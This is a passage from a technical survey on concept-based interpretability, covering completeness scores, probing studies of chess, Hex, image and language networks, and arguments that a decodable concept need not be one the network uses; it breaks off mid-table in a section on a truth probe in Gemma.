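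Overlap differs between networks, so each network in effect gets its own list, which is a more serious problem for comparisons. Removing duplicates according to a network's own directions has the same drawback. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) did this in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, with 70 concepts that an algorithm had found in an image classifier. They dropped one of any two concepts whose directions had a cosine above 0.95 (an angle of less than about 18 degrees), which left 53.

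It is usually better to group related concepts by meaning before scoring any network, average within each group, and then average over the groups. Nine versions of "threats" then count as one idea in every network. Someone still has to decide which concepts belong together, but readers can see the decision and disagree with it.

### Concepts missing from the list

A list can also leave out concepts that a network carries. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer version of the Network Dissection paper, points out that the method gives a low score to a unit that detects something absent from Broden. Concept completeness is an attempt to measure how much a list leaves out, based on either the network's predictions or its activations.

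Yeh and colleagues test whether the later layers of a network could still do their job if they received only the listed concepts. Each concept is a direction in one layer. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each part of an input, such as a patch of an image, compute how strongly the activations point in each concept's direction, and set weak values to zero.
2. Train a small network to turn these numbers back into activations for the layer.
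3. Feed the rebuilt activations to the remaining layers, which stay frozen, and measure how often the final answer matches the true label.

The score is then

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance).

They applied this to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four learned concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.8%. Two responded mostly to negative phrases and the other two mostly to positive ones.

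That doesn't make the network poor in concepts or the list of four rich, because completeness only shows whether a list is sufficient for a task, and an easy task needs few concepts. Here the network has to give one of two answers, so even the single concept "positive review" could be nearly complete. A network that recognises handwritten digits could also represent whether a 4 has an open or a closed top, but a list can omit that distinction and still be complete, because recognising a 4 doesn't require it. Completeness suffers only when the list omits something the task needs. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo, 2026) describes such a case, in which several handwritten letters have exactly the same listed concepts, so a network that works only from the list can't tell them apart.

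A low score also doesn't measure how many concepts are missing. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that detects m independent yes/no features, each present half the time, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are present. Completeness is 1 when the list includes all m features. If even one is missing, the others don't help predict the output and completeness is 0, so a list with nine of ten features would score the same as an empty one.

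The formula also uses the true labels, not the network's own answers. If the network and its concept-based copy are each wrong on a different 10% of inputs, completeness is 1, although in a two-class task they disagree on 20% of inputs. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how closely the best possible function of the concepts can match the network's outputs. This definition is better if the aim is to explain the network, including its mistakes.

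*CBM-Bench* (2026) replaces the single figure with curves for networks that predict from a layer of concepts. It ranks concepts by how much hiding each one changes the score of the correct class, then removes or restores them in that order and tracks performance. The curves show whether a few concepts account for most of the performance, which a completeness score for the full list can't show.

### Variance is not a count of concepts

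Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2026), in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, object that a list can reproduce predictions while covering only a small part of what a layer represents. They project the activations onto the space that the concept directions span, meaning everything that can be built by adding multiples of those directions. Completeness is then

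κ = variance of the projected activations / total variance of the activations.

They tested the concept lists for three systems that manage internet traffic, each with 3,096 activations:

| System | Concepts | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing video quality | 16 | 13.33% |
| Controlling congestion | 8 | 8.65% |
| Detecting denial-of-service attacks | 10 | 12.67% |

On average, 16 random directions would cover only 16 / 3,096 = 0.5% of the variance, so the concepts cover between 25 and 40 times as much. Because this random baseline depends on the network's width, κ is hard to compare between networks of different widths. In synthetic tests with a little noise, Niedermayer and colleagues found that κ fell as the number of activations grew, even when the list contained every concept.

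Niedermayer and colleagues therefore added a second score. It keeps the principal components with the most variance, as many as the concepts can span essentially in full, and measures the share of the total variance that these components hold. The list for congestion control scored about 76% with eight concepts, and the other two scored between 58% and 64%. They take this as a sign that a few well-chosen concepts can be more useful than a longer list.

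The 76% score is weak evidence that "increasing packet loss" and the other seven concepts were the right ones to list. Almost any eight directions, including random ones, span the space of the top eight components once they are projected onto it. The score therefore mainly shows that about eight components hold 76% of the variance in that network.

κ has one advantage over a mean, which is that a perfect synonym adds no new direction and so leaves it unchanged. But even κ doesn't count concepts, because it depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose a layer stores ten independent concepts in ten units, each with a variance of 1. A list with one of these concepts has a κ of 10%. Multiplying that unit's activation by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights for it by 10 leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. But the unit's variance is now 100, so κ for the same list is 100 / 109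 = 92%, even though unpenalised linear probes can still read the other nine concepts as well as before.

The two forms of completeness are related in one direction. Kůr and colleagues prove that if concepts allow a good reconstruction of the activations, they also allow a good reproduction of the outputs:

output error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where L is the most that the later layers can amplify a change in the activations. The converse fails, because concepts can reproduce the outputs without reconstructing everything else in the layer. In an image classifier, the output error was only about a quarter of this limit just before the final layer, and a tenth of it at an earlier point. Much of what the concepts failed to reconstruct lay in directions that hardly affected the output. Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk, that a feature with little variance may be critical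 to a decision.

Neither form of completeness shows which concepts are missing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could help, because it learns its features without a list. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses SAE features to look for gaps in sets of test questions. It calls a feature missing if the questions hardly activate it. Of the remaining features, it marks the least active tenth as underrepresented and the most active tenth as overrepresented. A similar check on a concept list would look for features that are often active but match no listed concept. This can find candidates for missing concepts, but only among the features the SAE has learned.

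### When a fixed list is legitimate

A fixed list is still legitimate when the question is about the concepts on it. For example, someone may want to know whether a network trained on human moves carries more of Stockfish's evaluation terms than one trained only to win. Concepts outside Stockfish are irrelevant to that question, and a low κ is no objection. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* gives two practical reasons for keeping Stockfish's terms. They allow comparison with McGrath and colleagues' results, and chess players understand them. A fixed list becomes a problem when a study uses it as a sample of all human chess concepts, or of everything the network represents.

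In either case, a study should publish the full list with the rule or labelled examples behind each concept, and say whether its authors fixed the list before seeing any scores. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) found that the choice of data set for the concepts also strongly affects the resulting explanations, and concluded that the explanations hold only for images like those in that data set.

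Publishing each concept's score lets readers regroup the list and recompute the result. In the original example, dropping any one of the five concepts leaves Q with the higher mean. But on the two tactical concepts alone, pin and fork, P leads by 0.65 to 0.55. Researchers who report both results can say that Q represents more of the full list, while P represents more of the tactics. To make a claim about chess concepts in general, they would also have to explain how they chose the list from those concepts and show that the ranking holds on other reasonable lists.

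## What unweighted comparisons of networks have found

A stronger network isn't always richer in concepts, though people often expect it to be. Training makes many human concepts easier to decode, but researchers have also found one network that plays almost perfectly while barely representing a basic concept, and another whose play changes sharply while its concept detection scores hardly change.

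In these studies, "stronger" can mean a later copy of the same network, a network set to imitate better players, or a larger model. Most of the studies report a separate score for each concept, and none weights concepts by importance.

### Chess networks during training

The best support for the claim comes from following one network through training. McGrath and colleagues probed every layer of AlphaZero's network at many points during 1,000,000 training steps. They used the same positions from human games each time, so any change in a score had to come from a change in the network.

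Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's evaluation of a position. The probes' score started to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. Scores for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, when the network's preferred opening moves were also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results.

Check, threats and the chance to capture a queen became easier to predict over the first few layers. One reason is that each convolution combines only neighbouring squares, so it takes several layers for information about a distant bishop to reach the piece it attacks. The score for a mate threat kept rising through the whole network.

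Not every score rose with training. For material imbalance, one of Stockfish's evaluation terms, scores in the later layers fell after about 100,000 steps. Comparing only those layers would rank the longer-trained network lower on this concept. Several pawn concepts had low scores even at their peak, and a few concepts stayed near zero everywhere. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on the probe's weights lowered the pawn scores, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe may need more activations to track them.

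The penalty may also explain some of the increases. The probes could predict each side's piece count from the input, but they could predict the difference between the counts only after the network was trained. A linear probe without a penalty can compute this difference from the input, so training only concentrated the information in a few activations.

AlphaZero's network isn't public, so Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the experiment on Leela Chess Zero, an open project whose volunteers supply the computing power for self-play. They probed 12 saved copies of a network with nearly the same architecture, using eight concepts and a control with random labels. The results were strikingly similar. Check became strongly decodable first, then threats to either side's queen, and pawn concepts were strongest in early layers.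 This makes it unlikely that the AlphaZero results were an accident of one network. But the two systems also share a training method, so the agreement doesn't show that other strong chess networks develop in the same way. (*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* probes one of these, the network in Stockfish.)

### Strong play without a clear concept

Miniature chess gives a stricter test because optimal play is known. Hammersborg and Strümke searched the full game tree of their 4 × 5 variant and found that best play leads to a draw. Their trained network drew almost all its games, but "in check" was only weakly decodable throughout training, even though being in check severely limits the legal moves. The other three concepts did emerge. Material advantage came first, followed by threats to the queen after about 30 of the 100 training iterations and mate threats after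 about 50.

The 6 × 6 network did learn to represent check, but material advantage and mate threats were already detectable in it before training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's larger size and its skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and so preserve information about the board. A high score for these two concepts is therefore little evidence of the network's strength. The two networks differ in size and architecture as well as board, so it isn't clear why only one represented check.

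Hex allows a more direct comparison between concepts and play. Two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) examined an AlphaZero-style agent for a 9 × 9 board at 21 points in its training. They tested nine concepts that Hex players use. One is the bridge, in which two pieces can be connected through either of two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other.

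For each concept, they generated 2,500 artificial boards and trained linear probes on every layer. They then scrambled the boards, applying the same random rearrangement of cells to each one, and trained control probes on the agent's activations for these. The scrambled boards hold the same information but make no sense as Hex positions. The selectivity score is the difference in accuracy between the original and control probes. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, this one keeps the labels and changes the input, so it measures how much the probe benefits from what the network has learned about normal Hex boards.

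Lovering and colleagues also tested behaviour with about 100 boards per concept. In most of these tests, the agent could win only by answering the opponent's forcing moves correctly. By the end of training, it passed the tests for all the concepts that help a player connect pieces. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. Filling one wastes a move, but the agent did so in 25% of the tests. Probe scores for such concepts were lower too. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a wasted move if it wins anyway. A strong player can therefore score badly on a concept that human players consider important if ignoring it rarely loses it the game.

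The agent's play started to improve about halfway through training, before the probe scores did, although both levelled off near the end. This is probably because the agent's search found the right moves first and the network then learned to imitate the search. So at some points in training, the agent could already play a concept that probes could not yet read well from its network. The exact order is less certain, because Lovering and colleagues date the first improvement to a 5% rise over the starting value, and a 5% rise in passed tests may not reflect the same amount of learning as a 5% rise in probe accuracy.

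They also found that the best layer for decoding a concept depends on how soon the concept matters. A pattern was easiest to decode in the final layers when it could win the game immediately, and in the middle layers when it was useful only later. Networks with two and four layers behaved similarly. Comparing networks at the last layer would therefore favour those that are good at finishing games.

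### Networks that imitate human players

Researchers can vary skill more directly by training networks to imitate players of different levels. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* probed such networks and found that many concepts were easier to decode in those imitating stronger players. Simple concepts were easiest to decode in early layers, while complex ones became decodable in later layers.

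*Maia-2* (2024), which introduced the network of that name, reported a similar effect within a single network. For some concepts, probes were more accurate when the network was set to a higher rating.

Jiao and colleagues later tested Maia-2 with their much larger list of 172 concepts and found that the rating setting had almost no effect on probe accuracy. They used positions where the network blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. In 93.6% of these positions, the weaker settings failed to deal with at least one listed concept that stronger settings handled. On held-out positions grouped by concept, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% in the lowest rating band to 89.4% in the highest. But mean probe accuracy stayed at about 96%, and probes trained at one rating worked well at the others, with a modest loss.

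This is strong evidence that better play doesn't require richer representations, because the positions and the network's weights are the same at every rating. It is weaker evidence about separately trained networks. Maia-2's weights must support both its best and worst play, so it may compute the same concepts at every setting and use them differently. A network trained only on beginners' games would benefit less from learning those concepts, which could explain why the study of networks at several skill levels found an increase.

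The choice of concepts may also have affected the result. Average accuracy was 96%, which leaves little room for scores to rise. All 172 concepts can be calculated from the current board, and Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test plans over several moves or long-term judgements. Stronger settings might differ more on those. The increases in *Maia-2* were also limited to some concepts, and an average can hide such increases.

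### Deeper layers and unfamiliar positions

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, argue that good play and human concepts are in tension. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They took six concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre, from 1,500 positions that experts had labelled by strategic theme.

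They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network. For standard chess, an ordinary linear probe was about 70–85% accurate in the early layers and 50–65% accurate at layer 15. They conclude that the representations the network uses to win games diverge from human thinking.

They also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank and so makes memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of sparse linear probes trained on standard chess:

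| Concept | Tested on standard chess | Tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Accuracy fell for all six concepts with all three kinds of probe, by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points. The average drop was 7.6 points, smaller than the 10–20% that Lomasov and colleagues describe. The differences between concepts are not reliable, because each concept has only 40 Chess960 positions, and a probe that detects 75% of 40 cases has a standard error of about 7 points.

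They take the drop as a sign that the network memorises patterns instead of understanding principles, but the probe could be at fault. A probe trained on standard positions may rely on arrangements of pieces that often accompany a knight outpost in normal games, just as Klein's probes relied on gender to identify surgeons. Training probes on Chess960 positions alone didn't settle whether the probe or the network was responsible, because 240 positions are very few for a layer with 1,024 activations per token. The network also plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess, so in this case weaker play and lower scores do coincide.

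The decline in deeper layers is weak evidence against the claim that stronger networks are richer, because it compares layers of one network rather than networks of different strength. If each concept is measured at the layer where it scores highest, the high early scores still count. AlphaZero's scores for threats also fell in late layers, but its scores for mate threats rose, so depth doesn't affect every human concept the same way.

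The low scores also don't show that the information is gone. The most flexible of the three probes, a small neural network that reads all the tokens, reached only 57–67% on standard chess, well below both linear probes. With enough data it should have done at least about as well, so the probes probably had too few examples. The study also has no probe trained directly on the board, so it isn't clear how much of the high accuracy at layer 2 is due to the network's processing.

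Scoring a strong network against a list of human concepts can also underrate it. *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023) gives the example of AlphaZero's tendency to advance pawns at the edge of the board, which people noticed by studying its games. The paper argues that using human knowledge to study a machine's knowledge limits what researchers can find. If a network improves by learning concepts that people don't have, its score on a human list may stay the same or fall.

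### Image networks with different training

*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2025) compared four vision transformers with the same architecture to study how the training task affects the way concepts are organised. One learned to classify labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. CLIP learned to match images with texts. DINO and MAE learned without labels, DINO by giving consistent outputs for altered versions of an image and MAE by filling in missing parts.

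They used no probes or concept list. Instead, they clustered the activations for image patches in each layer and treated every cluster as a concept. To compare two layers, P and Q, they considered every pair of patches i and j and measured how similar their cluster memberships were in each layer:

alignment = 1 − average of |similarity in P(i, j) − similarity in Q(i, j)|.

The alignment is 1 if both layers group the patches the same way. DINO and MAE were more similar to each other than to the other two networks, and all four were more alike in their early layers than in their late ones.

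Vielhaben and colleagues studied organisation within a layer by drawing maps that placed related clusters close together. At layer 6 of 12, the four networks looked similarly organised, mostly by shapes, structures and parts of objects. At layer 11, clusters of dogs formed a clear group in CLIP, DINO and MAE, while the classifier's clusters were much less organised by meaning. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that more supervision tends to reduce semantic organisation, and suggest that a classifier may benefit from pushing similar classes apart to avoid confusing them.

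Four networks are few for such a general conclusion, and CLIP differs from the others in both its training images and its task. The judgement about organisation also relies on looking at the maps, which are least trustworthy for the classifier's late layers. From layer 8 onward, the method preserved the distances between the classifier's activations much less well, and repeated runs agreed less.

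Even if the finding is right, it concerns a different property from richness. A linear probe might detect dogs equally well whether the dog clusters lie together or far apart. The number of clusters in the classifier also rose sharply at layer 10, so counting clusters could make the classifier look richer as its organisation declined. The study doesn't rank the four networks by strength either, so it can't show that stronger image networks have fewer concepts. Bau and colleagues found earlier that deeper and wider image networks have more concepts in single units. That result is more relevant, though it depends on the choice of axes.

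### Language models of different sizes

The largest of these comparisons, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026), covers 25 language models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. Li and Kim tested whether the models' activations distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

Their probe is the direction from the average activation of ungrammatical sentences to that of grammatical ones. They fitted it on 1,600 example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 data sets, each covering a different grammatical contrast. They repeated this 100 times per model. A probe succeeded on a data set if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least 5 percentage points on average. The aggregate score is the share of data sets where the probe succeeded.

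This share ranged from 13.4% for Pythia-14M, the smallest model, to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B, the largest. Size predicted success better than anything else they examined. When they instead fitted each probe to a single data set and tested it on 40, size accounted for 59% of the variation between models. In this test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 scored highest, at 94.4%.

Probe accuracy improved more with model size than the accuracy of the models' own sentence probabilities. Even Pythia-14M gave the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability more often than chance. In small models, comparing these probabilities identified the grammatical sentence better than comparing probe outputs, by up to 13.4 percentage points. This gap shrank as models grew, and the probe eventually led by up to 6.9 points. Larger models therefore seem to make grammaticality easier to read linearly, beyond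 what their better predictions alone would suggest.

Li and Kim used only the final layer, though, and a small model might represent grammar more clearly in an earlier one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) chose the best layer for each of six models and found a less regular pattern. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than Llama-3.2-1B on agreement between pronouns and the nouns they refer to (0.89 against 0.80), but lower on quantifiers such as "every" (0.64 against 0.70). OLMo-3-7B scored lower on pronoun agreement, quantifiers and ellipsis than OLMo-2-7B, its predecessor of the same size.

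Results for other concepts vary even more:

- *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) looked for signs in a model's activations of whether it knows a fact. The probes' advantage over a random baseline grew steadily across four Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.
- *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether probes could tell which items a prompt had paired together. They stayed near chance for Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. From 1 billion upward, all the models reached similar accuracy, between 0.65 and 0.71.
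- *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes to predict the language proficiency of the people who wrote a set of texts. Larger Qwen models generally did better on texts from the same sources as the training data. On texts from other sources, the best model changed irregularly from layer to layer.

The proficiency study also shows how much an average depends on the choice of probe. Averaged over all layers and probes, the model with 4 billion parameters scored higher than the one with 8 billion, because one kind of probe, linear regression, did unusually badly on the larger model. Without linear regression, the larger model was ahead by 0.002, effectively a tie.

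### Why the comparisons disagree

The claim holds best for early training, when AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero acquired many human concepts as they learned to play. Language models also give it some support, particularly when the comparison includes very small ones. It does not hold in general, because the 4 × 5 chess network played almost perfectly with only a weak representation of check, and Maia-2's scores stayed the same while its play improved greatly.

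Some of the apparent advantage of large models may come from their probes needing fewer labelled examples. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that the effect of labels on a probe's error depends on D × √N, where D is the number of labels and N is the model's number of parameters. By this rule, 1,000 labels bring a probe on a model with 16 billion parameters as close to its best possible accuracy as 4,000 labels bring a probe on a model with 1 billion. If both probes get 1,000 labels, the larger model can score higher even if the two would be equal with unlimited data.

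Li and Kim's largest model has 1,000 times as many parameters as their smallest. If the same rule applied to grammaticality, training a probe on their 1,600 sentences with the largest model would be equivalent to training it on about 50,000 with the smallest. Their simple probe may need fewer labels than the rule implies, so this is only a rough guide to how large the effect could be. Training each probe with several numbers of labels would show whether the gap between two models closes as the labels increase. If it does, the larger model makes the concept easier to learn from few examples. That is a real difference between the models, but it doesn't mean the larger one contains more concepts.

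## Why a decodable concept need not be a used one

Detection scores measure what probes can decode from a network. People who compare networks usually want to know something else, namely how many concepts each network works with when it chooses a move or a word. A tempting argument gets from one to the other:

1. Probes can decode a concept from the network's activations.
2. Training keeps information that helps with the task and discards the rest.
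3. So the network uses the concept.
4. So a network with a higher aggregate score has more concepts at work.

The first step is a measurement, which baselines and control tasks can check. The other steps can fail even if the measurement is right.

### Training keeps information that the task doesn't need

The second step is partly true. Training corrects errors in the output, so it tends to build up information that prevents them. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in their two Pythia models. They took the gradient g of the training loss with respect to a layer's activations, which shows how the loss would respond to small changes in them. They then computed how much of it lies in the directions U that a probe uses for a concept:

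share = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖².

They compared this share with the share for random directions, and corrected it using a control task. In 20 of 24 cases, the result peaked before the concept's selectivity rose most steeply, so the loss usually became sensitive to a concept's directions before the concept became much easier to read. For parts of speech, the sensitivity then fell, even though probe scores usually keep rising during training. A high probe score late in training may therefore partly reflect what mattered earlier.

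Training puts much less pressure on a network to remove information that is merely useless. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense can't help classify these pairs because it never varies. They trained some networks on this set and others on an equally large random sample of the full collection. Then they trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences.

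For one design, the probes were 81.04% accurate on the network trained only on the past tense and 81.14% accurate on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the test for whether the subject was singular or plural, and likewise for the object, with four network designs. In the twelve comparisons, making the property useless for the task lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points.

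Much of the information came from the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent each word. The networks started with pretrained vectors, and tense may well have been useful in that earlier training. When they started with random vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to between 61% and 64%. This was still above guessing, and it was again about the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

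A training set with only one tense is an imperfect test, because the network gains nothing from discarding tense either. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also created a task in which the useless property varied. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted a c at a random later position in half the strings, as noise. Probes still detected whether a string contained a c, with accuracy considerably above chance.

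Larger networks kept more of this noise. Task accuracy hardly changed between 10 and 600 hidden units, but probes for the letter c did worse on the smaller networks. Ranking these networks by probe score would make the larger ones look richer, although the extra content did not help with the task. Some of large language models' advantage on concept lists could have the same cause.

### Networks can ignore information that would help

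The third step assumes that a network will use the helpful information it has. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained classifiers on images that showed a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or a dress in the bottom half. The task was to identify the garment, but in the training images each garment always came with the same digit.

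The network learned to classify images by the digit. On test images where the usual pairing of digit and garment was broken, its accuracy in the worst group was 0%. But a linear probe on its last convolutional layer could tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. The garment was decodable and was what the network was supposed to identify, but it didn't determine the network's answer. The probe was much less accurate when photographs of cars and trucks replaced the clothes. Cars and trucks are far harder to tell apart than digits, and the network had apparently learned less about them.

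Language models can also give a wrong answer when the right one is decodable. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on a model's final layer, using only trials where the model had picked the wrong value from a set of candidates. In one setting, the probe identified the correct value in 73.9% of these trials, compared with about 2% for guessing.

Other studies changed the activations directly. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found that a state connected with risk-taking could be decoded from Gemma's activations, but that steering this state didn't control the model's answers. It leaves open whether this is specific to Gemma or to tasks with numeric answers. *Amnesic Probing* (2021) found no correlation in BERT between how well probes detect a property and how much the property matters for predicting words.

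### One function, many representations

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still get different richness scores. Suppose the inputs are two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, each with a variance of 1, and the task is to output x₁. Here are two networks with two hidden units that do this perfectly:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit, h₁ | x₁ | x₁ + x₂ |
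| Second hidden unit, h₂ | 0 | x₂ |
| Output | h₁ | h₁ − h₂ |
| R² of a linear probe for x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| R² of a linear probe for x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| **Mean R²** | 0.5 | 1 |

B scores twice as high as A, but the extra concept has no effect on its output, because the last step cancels it. (Changing h₂ alone would change the output, so a careless intervention could make x₂ look important.)

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived a formula for all the solutions of this kind of network, in which each layer only takes weighted sums of its inputs. Some solutions differ only by a change of axes that the next layer undoes, as with the rotated AlexNet units, and a linear probe without a penalty would score them equally. Other solutions, like network B, have a hidden layer that carries inputs the task doesn't need. The solutions can vary so much that Braun and colleagues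 could choose weights that make the hidden activations of the training items form the shape of an elephant.

A nonlinear network's hidden representations can also change without affecting its output. For example, we can add hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. In a chess network, such units could detect pins and forks, which would raise the network's richness score without changing its moves.

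None of this shows that ordinary training produces such networks. Braun and colleagues looked for requirements that would make the hidden layer reflect the task. Robustness to noise in the weights does this, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. In the example, small random errors with variance σ² in every weight add about 3σ² to A's mean squared error and 7σ² to B's. Methods that keep weights small also favour A. So how far training discards useless information depends on the training method, and two networks could differ in richness for that reason alone.

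Real language models also differ in how much they use the concepts that can be decoded from them. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested how well directions in four models identify the broader category a word belongs to, and how well editing those directions changes the models' word predictions. Llama 3.2 3B scored relatively well on both. The much larger Qwen3 14B often had reasonable accuracy, but the edits had little effect, so its decodable categories are weak evidence of what drives its predictions.

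### Strength and role

A concept's share of the activations need not reflect how much the network uses it, so weighting concepts by that share can mislead. The rescaling example for κ, the variance-based completeness score, showed that this share can change without affecting the output. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) shows that ordinary training produces large differences in strength between features that play the same role.

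One experiment trained a small network with 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained network reported both perfectly on new data. The experiment measured each feature's strength by R², the share of the variance in the network's activations that the feature explained. This reverses the usual probe, which predicts the feature from the activations.

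*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the experiment, reports that the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. An ordinary linear probe would score both features at or near 1, because the network's final step is a linear classifier that makes no mistakes.

The network made full use of the hard feature, the weaker of the two. When Lampinen and colleagues moved the activations along one feature's direction, they could flip the network's answer about that feature for every test input without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature even needed a smaller shift than the easy one.

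Part of the gap came from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The gap also arose because a hard feature can be represented in more ways, so its variance can be spread over several patterns. When the network was trained on the hard feature first and the researchers counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the training examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

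The direction of the bias can depend on the architecture. Among networks trained to output the colour, texture and shape of an object, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. Those with skip connections represented shape most strongly, although they still learned colour more easily. In a different task with three objects per image, both kinds represented colour and texture most strongly. A comparison based on strength could therefore find a large difference between two networks that output the same properties equally well.

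This is a problem for any method that starts with the directions of highest variance. Keeping only the top two principal components of the small network's activations preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. Lampinen and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to have the same bias, because they are trained to minimize the squared error of reconstructed activations. A feature with little variance contributes little to that error, so an SAE may leave it out even if the network relies on it.

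Direct comparisons of networks can mislead in the same way. A network trained on both features looks very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

### Computing with encrypted concepts

A network could also use a concept that ordinary probes can't read. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and decrypting it gives what the same calculation would have produced on the original data.

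One such scheme hides a bit m, which is 0 or 1, in the number

c = m + 2r + pq.

The secret key p is a large odd number, and r and q are random, with r small. To decrypt c, the key holder divides it by p and takes the remainder, which is odd if m was 1 and even if m was 0.

With p = 101, the numbers 714 and 1,217 both stand for 1 because their remainders, 7 and 5, are odd. Their product is 868,938, whose remainder, 35, is also odd, so it stands for 1 × 1 = 1. Their sum is 1,931, whose remainder, 12, is even, so it stands for 0, which is correct because 1 + 1 is even. Additions and multiplications like these can be combined into any calculation on bits, though a real scheme needs far larger numbers and a way to stop the random part from growing too large.

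Without the key, 714 and 1,217 have nothing obvious in common, and one is even and the other odd. If p and q are large enough, a linear probe on such numbers would predict the hidden bits no better than guessing, even though the whole calculation depends on them.

A chess network is unlikely to learn encryption. Lampinen and colleagues say that encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that such inefficiency may push learned networks towards simpler formats. Training did produce a milder case in Pálsson and Björnsson's chess autoencoder, whose later layers rebuilt the board from 32 numbers that a linear probe could read only partly. Ravichander and colleagues consider a failed probe more informative than a successful one. That is reasonable for simple concepts in ordinary networks, but a failed probe still doesn't prove that the network isn't using the concept.

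### Inside a truth probe

Even if a network uses the direction a probe finds, the probe's weights may not show which parts of that direction matter. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Their probe was a direction in layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

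An SAE broke the layer's activations down into 16,384 features, each with a direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways:

- by alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, where w is the probe's direction
- by the average size of the gradient |∂M/∂fᵢ|, where M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False"

The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, and the overlap was between 11% and 14% for the other list sizes. Two lists of 100 features chosen at random would share fewer than one on average.

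They then removed features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped up to 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't a sign that it had stopped working.

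Further tests make the result less simple. These are averages over five runs:

| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
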